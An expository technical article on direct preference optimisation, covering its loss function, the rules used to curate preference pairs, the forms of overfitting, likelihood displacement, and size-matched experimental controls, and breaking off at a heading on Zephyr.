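# Data curation and overfitting in direct preference optimisation

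## Preference pairs, direct preference optimisation and the rules used to curate them

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example, called a preference pair, contains a prompt and two responses to it. The response that a judge rated better is labelled chosen, and the other is labelled rejected. The judge may be a person but is now usually another language model. Training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, and developers hope the effect generalises to prompts outside the training set.

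Generating responses takes little compute, so a developer often has more candidate pairs than are worth training on. Data curation means deciding which pairs to keep, including how many to keep per prompt, how far two responses may differ in length, and what to do with near-ties and doubtful labels. Curation rules can reduce overfitting, or worsen it if they are badly chosen. A model overfits when it fits the training pairs in ways that do not carry over to new prompts or to the quality that the labels are meant to measure.

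DPO comes late in training. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a model that continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers then teaches it the form of a helpful reply, and DPO normally starts from the SFT model. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a fully documented open recipe, used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The open models in *Olmo 3* (2025) went through the same three stages.

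### The loss

The older way of learning from preferences takes two steps. Developers train a reward model to score responses, then use reinforcement learning to raise those scores while penalising the language model for drifting from where it started. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a loss that does without the separate reward model. For a single preference pair it is:

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,\rho(y_c)-\beta\,\rho(y_r)\bigr),\qquad \rho(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

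Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. Its logarithm is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The log-ratio $\rho(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ measures how far training has raised or lowered the response's log-probability. $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer sets. Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs in the dataset.

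Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, which is beta times the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability of a response to the reference model's. The implicit margin is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, and the loss on a pair falls as its margin grows. Before the first update the two models are identical, so every margin is 0 and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69.

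Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives the gradient in full. Each update pushes up the log-probability of the chosen response and pushes down that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the pair's current margin. The logistic factor is one half at the start, close to 1 for a pair that the model orders wrongly by a wide margin, and close to 0 for one that it orders correctly by a wide margin. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses, the margin also grows when both probabilities fall and the rejected one falls further, which Lambert notes often happens.

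The role of beta is clearest from where the loss comes from. The reinforcement-learning version seeks the model $\pi$ that maximises the average reward $r(x,y)$ minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. That problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The derivation then assumes the Bradley–Terry model of choice, under which a judge prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$. The term in $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, because they answer the same prompt, so it cancels, and what remains is the DPO loss.

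Beta sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. To reach a margin of 2, the log-ratios of the two responses must differ by 20 when beta is 0.1, but by only 4 when beta is 0.5. A small beta therefore goes with large changes to the model, which is why Lambert treats beta as crucial for controlling over-optimisation.

Nothing in this loss adjusts for length. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.01 in both a 640-token chosen response and a 100-token rejected one. The log-ratios are then 6.4 and 1.0, and with a beta of 0.1 the margin is 0.54, all of it from length. Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in its response, written $|y|$:

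$$\ell_{\text{norm}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\frac{\rho(y_c)}{|y_c|}-\beta\,\frac{\rho(y_r)}{|y_r|}\right)$$

In the same example, both terms are now equal and the margin is 0. The example makes ordinary DPO look slightly worse than it is, because dividing by the reference model's probability already implicitly normalises for length to some extent. *SimPO* (2024) points this out and proposes a related loss without a reference model. Lambert and colleagues trace the normalised loss to the original DPO paper and credit *SimPO* with finding settings that made it practical.

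The two versions need very different values of beta. The final Tülu 3 models used the normalised loss with a beta of 5, which is much larger than 0.1, but the normalised loss divides it by the response length. That gives 0.05 per token for a 100-token response and less than 0.01 for a 640-token response. The normalised version is still in use. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) adopts it to counter length bias, and Liquid AI used a family of length-normalised objectives for its LFM2 models, according to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025).

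### From prompts to pairs

Most DPO datasets are based on the design that Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used in *UltraFeedback*. They gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and checked them for overlap with test sets. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17 and collected one response from each. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a rationale for its scores. It scored all four responses to a prompt in a single request so that it would apply the same standard to each.

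The pool's make-up was a precaution against a kind of overfitting. If one family of models always wrote the best responses, a model trained on the data could learn that family's style instead of what made the responses good. Cui and colleagues therefore included several sizes of the same family, so that similar styles would appear at different levels of quality.

Lambert and colleagues kept this structure for Tülu 3 but updated the pool of models and used GPT-4o as the judge. For some prompts, they paired a response from their own SFT model with one from another model. The SFT model's responses are on-policy, meaning that they come from the model about to be trained.

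The next step is to turn the scores into preference pairs. Four responses to a prompt can form six pairs, which would give UltraFeedback 383,802 pairs in total. The published total is 340,025, presumably because tied responses give no preference. Tülu 3's developers averaged each response's four aspect scores, took the response with the highest average as chosen, and drew the rejected one at random from those with a lower average. Changing one aspect score by one point changes the average by 0.25, so a small gap between two responses may depend on a single judgement.

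A common alternative pairs the best response with the worst. The LFM2 developers did this using scores from a jury of models, and broke ties in favour of on-policy responses. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on small models that read text from documents, instead describes pairing each of the five responses to an input with every other. This gave ten pairs per input and 237,260 candidate pairs before filtering.

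Some developers build preference pairs without a judge. For part of its data, the Olmo 3 team took the chosen response from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected response from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family. The idea behind these "delta pairs" is that the contrast between the two responses matters more than the quality of either. These pairs have no scores, so a rule that depends on a score gap cannot be applied to them unless someone scores the responses afterwards.

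### The rules

Between the candidate pairs and the training run stand the curation rules. Eight are common:

- A per-prompt cap limits how many preference pairs may share one prompt.
- A length filter drops pairs by the length of a response or by the difference in length between the two.
- A score-gap filter drops pairs whose scores lie too close together or, more rarely, too far apart.
- A quality filter sets an absolute standard, such as a minimum score for the chosen response.
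- A label check asks a second judge or a reward model whether the chosen response really is the better one.
- A prompt filter removes prompts that are unclear, off-topic or unsuitable for the model in question.
- Deduplication removes repeated or nearly identical prompts or pairs.
- Removal of test questions, or decontamination, deletes prompts that overlap with the benchmarks on which developers will measure the model.

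In practice, recipes combine several of these rules. For most of the data in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), developers scored responses from 1 to 10 and paired the best with the worst, with at most one pair per prompt. They kept a pair only if the top score exceeded 6, the gap was at least 2, and neither response had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. The Olmo 3 length filter instead limits the absolute difference to 100 tokens and applies only to the chat and multi-turn parts of the data.

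In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked the labels in five public datasets by scoring both responses in each pair with a separate reward model and comparing its ordering with the label. They also had a language model rate every prompt from very poor to excellent, then used the reward scores and prompt ratings to build a new mixture without noisy or redundant pairs. The Olmo 3 team used simpler prompt filters, removing or thinning out requests for images, which a text model cannot fulfil, and an excess of prompts that were only greetings.

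Decontamination needs a definition of overlap between training prompts and test questions. Lambert and colleagues counted a test question as matched when more than half of its tokens belonged to eight-token sequences that also appeared in a single training prompt. This rule catches a maths problem that differs from a test question only in its numbers, but it would miss a thorough paraphrase.

### One record, worked through

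In this invented example, a judge has scored four responses to one prompt on a scale from 1 to 5. Response A scores 4.5 and has 640 tokens, B scores 4.0 and has 180, C scores 3.0 and has 120, and D scores 1.5 and has 100. The better response comes first in each pair.

| Pair | Score gap | Length difference (tokens) | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.5 | 460 | 3.6 |
| A–C | 1.5 | 520 | 5.3 |
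| A–D | 3.0 | 540 | 6.4 |
| B–C | 1.0 | 60 | 1.5 |
| B–D | 2.5 | 80 | 1.8 |
| C–D | 1.5 | 20 | 1.2 |

A cap that keeps only the pair of best and worst responses selects A–D. A 100-token limit on the length difference, applied to all six pairs, keeps B–C, B–D and C–D. When the two rules are combined, their order determines whether the prompt yields one training pair or none, even with the same thresholds. If the cap comes first, it leaves only A–D, which exceeds the length limit by 440 tokens, so the prompt drops out of the dataset. If the length limit comes first, the cap then selects B–D, which has the widest score gap of the three remaining pairs.

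Published recipes do choose the pair before checking length, which is the order that loses the prompt. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) selects the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, then discards pairs that differ in length by more than 100 words. The LLM-jp-4 recipe also picks its pair before it checks the length ratio. Tülu 3's selection method would also lose the prompt in this example if someone added a 100-token limit afterwards, because A would always be the chosen response and all three of A's pairs exceed that limit.

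Filtering first also has a drawback, because it removes A, the response that the judge ranked highest, from training. The two orders also keep different numbers of prompts, so differences between the resulting models may be partly due to dataset size.

The form of the length rule also affects which pairs remain. A maximum length ratio of 1.5 keeps B–C and C–D but drops B–D, which the 100-token limit allows. Adding a minimum score gap of 2 to the 100-token limit leaves only B–D, and also requiring the chosen response to score above 4.0 would leave no pairs.

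### Three senses of overfitting

People who write about DPO use "overfitting" for at least three different problems, and a curation rule that helps with one may not help with another.

The narrowest form of overfitting is memorising the training pairs. When this happens, the implicit margin keeps widening on the training pairs but stops widening on held-out pairs. The loss has no finite optimum, so it does not indicate when to stop training. Curation affects how often the same text appears in training. If the dataset includes all six pairs from the invented record, each of the four responses appears three times per pass, whereas with a cap of one pair, only two of them appear, once each.

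Over-optimisation occurs when further training lowers the training loss while downstream performance falls. It can happen without memorisation, because preference labels only approximate quality. A model can keep getting better at predicting the labels, even on new pairs, while getting worse at the tasks its developers care about. Developers watch benchmarks because results on held-out pairs may not reveal this decline. The Olmo 3 team tuned the dataset size along with the learning rate to limit the total amount of optimisation.

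A model learns a shortcut when it picks up a feature that goes along with the chosen label. The usual example is length. *Olmo 3* gives two reasons why preference data favours long responses: model judges tend to prefer them, and larger models, which supply the chosen side of delta pairs, tend to write them. A model that learns from such data that longer is better will do well on held-out pairs from the same source, because they have the same bias.

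The invented record has this bias. The longer response is the better one in all six pairs, so length alone would predict every label. The 100-token limit leaves three pairs with smaller differences in length, but the longer response is still the better one in each.

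## How training on a finite set of pairs leads to overfitting

When a preference pair has a single label, DPO can always reduce the loss on that pair by increasing the implicit margin. If $d=\rho(y_c)-\rho(y_r)$ is the difference between the two log-ratios, the implicit margin is $\beta d$ and the loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta d)$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\sigma(\beta d)$ is the model's estimate of the probability that a judge would prefer the chosen response. The only label favours that response, so the best-fitting estimate is 100%, which the logistic function approaches only as $d$ tends to infinity.

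| Estimated probability | Margin | $d$ when beta is 0.1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 22 | 0.105 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 46 | 0.010 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 69 | 0.001 |

Small changes in the probability of each token can produce these differences. A difference of 46 multiplies the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by about $10^{20}$, but if each response has 200 tokens, the model can reach it by making every chosen token about 12% more likely and every rejected token about 11% less likely. Training slows as the difference grows, because the weight on the pair's update falls from 0.05 at the start to 0.001 at 99% confidence, but the weight never changes sign.

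### Repeated judgements and additional pairs

Now suppose that ten judges compare the same two responses, that seven prefer the first and three the second, and that all ten judgements go into the dataset. The average loss is

$$-0.7\log\sigma(\beta d)-0.3\log\sigma(-\beta d)$$

This average loss is lowest where $\sigma(\beta d)=0.7$. The margin there is $\log(7/3)$, or 0.85, so with a beta of 0.1 the best value of $d$ is about 8.5. Beyond that the loss rises, and at $d=46$ it is 1.39, twice its value before training. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that if judges prefer the first response with probability $p$, the margin that minimises the expected loss is $\log(p/(1-p))$, which is infinite when $p$ is 1.

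A dataset with only one of those ten judgements loses this information. If that judgement is one of the seven that favour the first response, the best value of $d$ rises from 8.5 to infinity. If it is one of the three that favour the second, the best value falls to minus infinity, and training pushes the model towards the response that most judges liked less.

Labelling different pairs on the same prompt does not have the same effect as labelling one pair repeatedly. In the invented record with responses A to D, all six labels agree with one ranking, so the model can keep lowering the loss by spreading the four implicit rewards further apart. A finite optimum requires labels that contradict each other, either directly or around a loop such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If developers derive the labels from one score per response, they cannot create a loop, however many pairs they extract.

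### Why the penalty fails to hold training back

Beta is supposed to keep the model near the reference model. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) explains why it cannot do so when labels are unanimous. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, DPO in effect maximises the average log-odds that a response beats its competitors, minus a penalty, scaled by beta, for moving away from the reference model. Log-odds grow without limit as a preference approaches certainty, so no finite penalty can balance them. When one of two responses always wins, the optimal model gives the other a probability of zero, whatever the value of beta.

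Few human preferences are unanimous, but small samples often make them look that way. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a response that is truly preferred 80% of the time. Three independent judgements would all favour it about half the time, and the preference in the data would then be 100%. They also suggest that the older method, which trains a separate reward model, suffers less because developers regularise that model in practice, so it underfits and its scores stay finite.

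The demonstration used three possible responses, no prompt, and one label for each of the three pairs, with the labels forming a consistent ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on the top response at every penalty strength tested. In the same setting, the probability of a response that never won a comparison went to zero.

Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the log-odds with the preference probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. The resulting loss on a pair is, up to a constant factor,

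$$\ell_{\text{IPO}}=\left(d-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

where $\tau$ plays the part of beta. With $\tau$ at 0.1 the target for $d$ is 5, and overshooting raises the loss. In the three-response problem, IPO stayed close to the reference model when $\tau$ was large. The evidence in the paper consists of toy problems with at most four responses, and it leaves language models to future work.

### The loss leaves the chosen response free to fall

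The loss depends only on $d$, so a model can reach a difference of 46 in many ways. It can raise the chosen response's log-ratio to 23 and lower the rejected one's to −23, or it can lower both, to −10 and −56 respectively. The loss is the same, but in the second case the chosen response has become about 22,000 times less likely than before training. The lost probability has to go to other responses, and the loss does not determine which.

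In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model has a separate adjustable parameter for each response. They prove that, for any positive beta, every global minimum of the loss then gives all the rejected responses a probability of zero, while the chosen responses need only keep a probability above zero. The optimal solutions therefore include models that almost never produce any response from the training data and put nearly all their probability on text that no judge has rated. Beta can slow the approach to such a solution but doesn't change which solutions are optimal.

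Real datasets meet some of these conditions. UltraFeedback's judge scored each response once, and keeping only the best and worst response to each prompt produces pairs that share no responses. Fisch and colleagues argue that the scenario is more realistic than it looks, because datasets have only one or a few annotations per pair while models have billions of parameters.

The assumption of a separate parameter per response is much less realistic. A language model uses the same weights for all its responses, so widening one margin shifts others, and conflicting labels on similar prompts can limit how far the margins widen. Shared weights could also worsen overfitting. If one feature, such as length, predicts nearly every label, the model can widen nearly all the margins at once by relying more on that feature. Developers also stop training after a finite number of steps, usually after one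 or a few passes over the data. So the theorem describes the direction in which the loss pushes the model, but only experiments can show how far the model moves in a real run.

Fisch and colleagues propose an alternative to DPO that first trains a reward model on the pairs, then trains the language model to match the differences between the reward model's scores, which are finite. On summarisation data that they had skewed so that longer summaries won no more than half the comparisons, this method beat both DPO and IPO. On ordinary helpfulness data, the difference was small. The method's best version won 65.8% of comparisons with the SFT model, and DPO won 64.2%.

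They also found that adding a pair that agrees with the existing ranking can shrink the gap IPO learns between the best and worst responses, which matters when deciding how many pairs to keep per prompt. Suppose the data ranks three responses through two pairs, best over middle and middle over worst, and IPO aims for a difference of $t$ on each. The best and worst responses end up $2t$ apart. Adding the pair that follows from the other two, best over worst, shrinks this gap to $4t/3$, because IPO aims for a difference of $t$ on the new pair as well.

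### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a fall in the chosen responses' log-probability while the training loss improves, and study where the lost probability goes. Displacement is benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, such as the same word with a space in front of it, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

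Training on a single example can make DPO lower the probability of the preferred answer. Razin and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on the preferred words, then trained each with DPO on one prompt at a time. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to answer in one word whether it agreed. When "No" was the chosen answer and "Never" the rejected one, the probability that OLMo-1B gave to "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. Because each run used one prompt and one-word answers, neither interaction between training pairs nor the complexity of long responses can explain the drop.

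One explanation involves how the model represents words. Each word has a vector, and the model scores a word by comparing that vector with its internal state. DPO pushes the state along the difference between the chosen and rejected words' vectors. If the two vectors are similar, they mostly cancel out, and the remainder may point towards an unrelated word or one with the opposite meaning.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H(y)$ be the sum of the internal vectors that the model computes at each position of response $y$. Then

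$$\text{CHES}(y_c,y_r)=\langle H(y_c),H(y_r)\rangle-\lVert H(y_c)\rVert^2$$

The score takes the inner product of the two sums, which is large when they point the same way, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen response's sum. To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by it and trained models on separate subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The chosen responses lost more probability in higher-scoring subsets and gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones. The subsets were equal in size, so the amount of data cannot explain this pattern. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the effect. However, the experiment measured the probability of the training responses, which is not a measure of quality.

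Razin and colleagues also measured behaviour, in an experiment that used DPO solely to train models to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two responses to each request from models that already refused most of them, labelled refusals as better, and broke ties with a reward model. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

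Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates by more than training on all the data with an SFT term added to the loss. The length adjustment was made because the raw score tends to be high when the rejected response is the longer one. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

The comparison did not include training on a random 5% of the pairs, so some of the protection may have come from training on less data. But less training alone would leave refusals near where they started, and here they went up. It is less clear how far the result extends. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is frequently benign in that setting.

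In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) trace a similar decline over time in a toy model with four prompts and ten responses. The chosen responses first gained probability, then lost it to responses that appeared in no pair. They attribute this to the rejected response. As its probability approaches zero, the gradient with respect to that probability becomes very large, while the gradient with respect to the chosen response's probability shrinks. Part of this imbalance comes from measuring in probabilities, since the gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities are equal and opposite. The decline was milder when both responses started with a high probability, as on-policy responses do, because the rejected response then takes longer to approach zero probability.

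### Over-optimisation of likelihood

Changes in the probability of the chosen response do not always match changes in the quality of a model's answers. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and a third loss, trying six settings of the main constant for each. They tracked the likelihood of held-out responses through one pass over the data, and used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers with those of other systems on 433 prompts.

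Neither a high likelihood for the better response nor a wide gap between the two responses reliably improved the answers, and mid-range values gave the best results. A somewhat lower likelihood was associated with more varied output and a better win probability, and a higher one with better recall of facts on two question-answering tests. Quality declined in the runs with very wide gaps, particularly for DPO and IPO after about 1,000 steps.

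At 32 pairs per step, 1,000 steps cover about half of the 62,600 pairs in the version of UltraFeedback used. The decline therefore began before the models had trained on any pair twice, so repetition cannot have caused it. The decline also occurred with IPO, although its loss has a finite target. DPO's lack of such a target can be only part of the explanation for over-optimisation, and a loss that has one does not automatically prevent it.

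With DPO and IPO, quality often began to fall around the time the spread of probability over the model's ten most likely next tokens stopped widening and began to narrow. This narrowing occurred as tokens from outside the better responses became dominant. Shi and colleagues propose the reversal as a warning sign, but they tested only two models from one company and used a closed reward model to judge quality.

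### What the 2026 theory guarantees

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) presents PEPO, a method with a formal guarantee. PEPO splits the pairs into several non-overlapping subsets and trains a separate DPO-style model on each, using a slightly more cautious loss. To generate text, it gives each response the lowest probability that any model assigns it, after a correction that puts the models' probabilities on a common scale. If a few odd pairs in one subset make a response likely under that subset's model, the response stays unlikely overall because the other models give it a low probability.

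The guarantee depends on how well the dataset covers good responses. Let $\pi^*$ be any model that one would like to match, $\pi_{\text{data}}$ the process that produced the responses in the dataset, and $\nu_0(x)$ the frequency of prompt $x$. The relevant quantity is

$$C^*=\sum_x\nu_0(x)\sum_y\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}$$

If the target model always gives the same response, and the data process produces that response a tenth of the time, $C^*$ is 10. If the process produces it once in a thousand times, $C^*$ is 1,000. With high probability, PEPO's shortfall relative to the target is at most proportional to $\sqrt{C^*/N}$, where $N$ is the number of pairs. The corresponding bound for ordinary DPO uses the largest value of $C^*$ over all possible models, which becomes huge if any possible response is rare in the data, even one that no good model would give.

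The proof assumes finite sets of prompts and responses, labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and a true reward with a known upper limit. The bound grows with the number of possible responses. For 100-token responses from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that number is about $10^{470}$, so the formula gives no useful figure for a language model. The formula would also require thousands of subsets, whereas two or three were enough in the experiments.

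Those experiments are still encouraging. On UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose over the first few passes and then dropped, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. At its best point with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons, while two earlier methods that also have guarantees reached 70.7% and 69.7%. The earlier methods' guarantees cover a wider range of models but require knowing the process that produced the responses, which is possible with on-policy data but not with UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a pool of 17 models.

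Wills and colleagues separate the error caused by limited data from error that more data cannot remove. If judges prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model implies that they prefer A to C about 84% of the time. If the true figure is 70%, no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences, even though the ranking is consistent. Their bounds cover how often training shifts the balance towards the response judges prefer, and they stress that this does not show that the model generates better text.

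Both sets of guarantees depend on a limit that ordinary DPO doesn't have. Wills and colleagues clip the scores in their finite-data results, and Barla and colleagues restrict the margins to a fixed range.

### Predictions for the curation rules

The predictions below follow from the arguments and small experiments above. Apart from the similarity filter, none of these authors tested the rules themselves.

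- A per-prompt cap should slow the growth of margins, because each response appears in fewer updates. It should not create a stopping point, since pairs derived from one set of scores never contradict each other. Keeping only the best and worst responses also produces the disjoint pairs in the theorem of Fisch and colleagues. If the total number of pairs stays fixed, a cap makes room for more prompts, which should improve coverage.
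- A length filter should reduce displacement if it removes pairs in which the rejected response is much longer. Removing pairs with a much longer chosen response could have the opposite effect, because those tend to have low CHES scores.
- A minimum score gap should remove pairs on which judges would often disagree, where the right margin is small and a single label pushes it towards infinity. The pairs that remain have more certain preferences, which are the ones that beta restrains least. A maximum gap should have the reverse effects.
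- A quality filter should help if it keeps good chosen responses in the data, because the guarantees depend on coverage of them. A threshold so strict that whole types of prompt disappear should do harm.
- A label check should remove pushes in the wrong direction. Discarding every disputed pair also discards the disagreement that could have given the loss a finite optimum, so keeping both judgements may work better.
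- A prompt filter should help only if the prompts it removes differ from those that users will send.
- Deduplication should slow memorisation when the copies carry the same label. When they carry opposite labels, keeping just one turns a finite optimum into an infinite one.
- Decontamination should leave the training dynamics almost unchanged, while making benchmark results a better guide to whether the model has overfitted.
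- A similarity filter should help most when both responses are of the same kind, such as two refusals, and least when they already differ clearly.

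## Dataset size, repeated passes and how overfitting is detected

A filter changes which pairs a model trains on, and it usually shortens training too. Simple arithmetic links the two:

$$\text{updates}\times\text{batch size}=\text{pairs}\times\text{passes}$$

An update is one change to the model's weights, the batch size is the number of pairs used for each update, and a pass (or epoch) uses every pair in the dataset once. If a developer filters 60,000 pairs down to 20,000 and keeps the batch size at 128, a single pass falls from about 469 updates to about 156. If the full run was long enough to over-optimise, the filtered run may do better only because it stopped sooner, in which case 20,000 pairs picked at random would have done just as well. If the full run was too short, the filtered run may do worse because it makes even fewer updates, even if the filter is good.

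### Size-matched and update-matched controls

A size-matched control is a model trained on a random subset the same size as the filtered one, with every other setting equal. If the model trained on the filtered set performs better, neither the smaller dataset nor the shorter training can explain the difference, because the control had both.

An update-matched control trains on the smaller and larger datasets for the same number of updates. This rules out shorter training as the explanation for any difference between the runs, but the run on the smaller dataset repeats its examples more often, so the difference may come from repetition.

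| Run | Pairs | Passes | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 60,000 | 1 | 469 |
| Filtered dataset | 20,000 | 1 | 156 |
| Size-matched control | 20,000 at random | 1 | 156 |
| Filtered dataset, matched to the full run's updates | 20,000 | 3 | 469 |

In single-pass training, the size-matched control is almost the same as the full run stopped a third of the way through. The two differ in the learning rate, which sets the size of each update and usually falls steadily to zero over the planned length of the run. A run stopped early misses the final phase of small updates. Checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from the full run are therefore an imperfect substitute for training on a random subset, but they avoid the need for a separate run.

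A random subset with the same number of pairs as a filtered dataset can still differ from it in other ways. A length filter tends to leave shorter responses, so the random subset contains more tokens. A filter may also shift the mix of topics, in which case the control should be sampled at random within each topic.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) compares its selected pairs with the full dataset and with random subsets of the same size. The selected pairs beat the full dataset in 88% of comparisons. They also consistently beat the other subsets of the same size, and this result supports the selection rule because dataset size is held constant. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) uses the same kind of control to test one criterion at a time. Among pairs whose scores vary little, it compares the higher-quality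 half with a random half. *AIR* (2025) adds curation rules one after another while keeping the dataset at 14,000 pairs.

Another design fixes the number of updates. In *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026), the filtered and unfiltered runs follow the same schedule, and the filter removes the contribution of the pairs it filters out from the loss. Both runs stop at update 115, and five matched random seeds give some idea of the noise. Each update in the filtered run averages over fewer pairs, so the runs still differ in the amount of data per update.

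*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tests a new loss. Training with it took twice as many updates per pass as ordinary DPO, so the researchers gave ordinary DPO a second pass over UltraFeedback to check whether extra updates help by themselves. This brought ordinary DPO to 7,580 updates, compared with 7,595 for the new method. The second pass did not consistently improve the results, so the extra updates could not account for the new method's gains.

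A full-data run also needs to be evaluated at intermediate checkpoints, because its final model may be well past its best. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) selects the prompts on which preferences vary most between responses. Training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts gave a win rate of 37.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark with a model as judge. The full-data run peaked at 36.5%, after about 64% of the data. That peak is a fairer comparison than the final checkpoint, and the half-point difference is too small, on a benchmark of 805 prompts, to show that the selected data were better. Training on the selected data still matched the full run's best result with a tenth of the prompts, but a run on a random 10% would be needed to show how much of this is due to the selection.

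### More prompts and more passes in Tülu 3

Lambert and colleagues tested longer training on both new and repeated material. When every pair had its own prompt, larger datasets gave better results on several benchmarks. Larger datasets also meant more updates, so this experiment alone cannot show whether the new data or the extra updates caused the gains. However, a companion test that added pairs without adding prompts produced no average gain, which suggests that the new prompts mattered more than the extra updates. Their final mixtures contained 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

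Lambert and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts that the model had already seen during SFT with unused prompts from the same sources. The unused prompts gave slightly better results, and the best mixture combined both kinds.

The evidence on repeated passes comes from trial runs on UltraFeedback, all starting from the same early SFT checkpoint. The runs below used length-normalised DPO with a batch size of 32.

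| Learning rate | Beta | Passes | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before DPO) | – | – | 55.7 |
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 2 | 3 | 46.8 |
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 10 | 3 | 55.2 |
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 15 | 3 | 55.7 |
| $1\times10^{-7}$ | 5 | 3 | 56.1 |

The first two runs differ only in the number of passes. Two more passes lowered the model's score by 3.9 points, to 2.3 points below its starting score.

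However, three passes with a learning rate one fifth as high gave 56.1, slightly better than no DPO at all. Raising beta also removed most of the damage, while lowering it to 2 made the damage far worse. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of passes gives a crude measure of how much optimisation took place. This product was $3 \times 10^{-7}$ for the run that scored 56.1, $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for the run that scored 57.3, and $15 \times 10^{-7}$ for the run that scored 53.4.

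Lambert and colleagues tried a single pass at only one setting of this loss, so the runs don't establish that one pass beats three when each has its own best learning rate and beta. They also don't show which kind of overfitting caused the drop. The model may have memorised pairs it saw three times, or it may have over-optimised in a way that would also have happened with fresh pairs. A single pass over three times as many pairs would help distinguish these explanations. The final Tülu 3 recipe used one pass.

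### Zephyr

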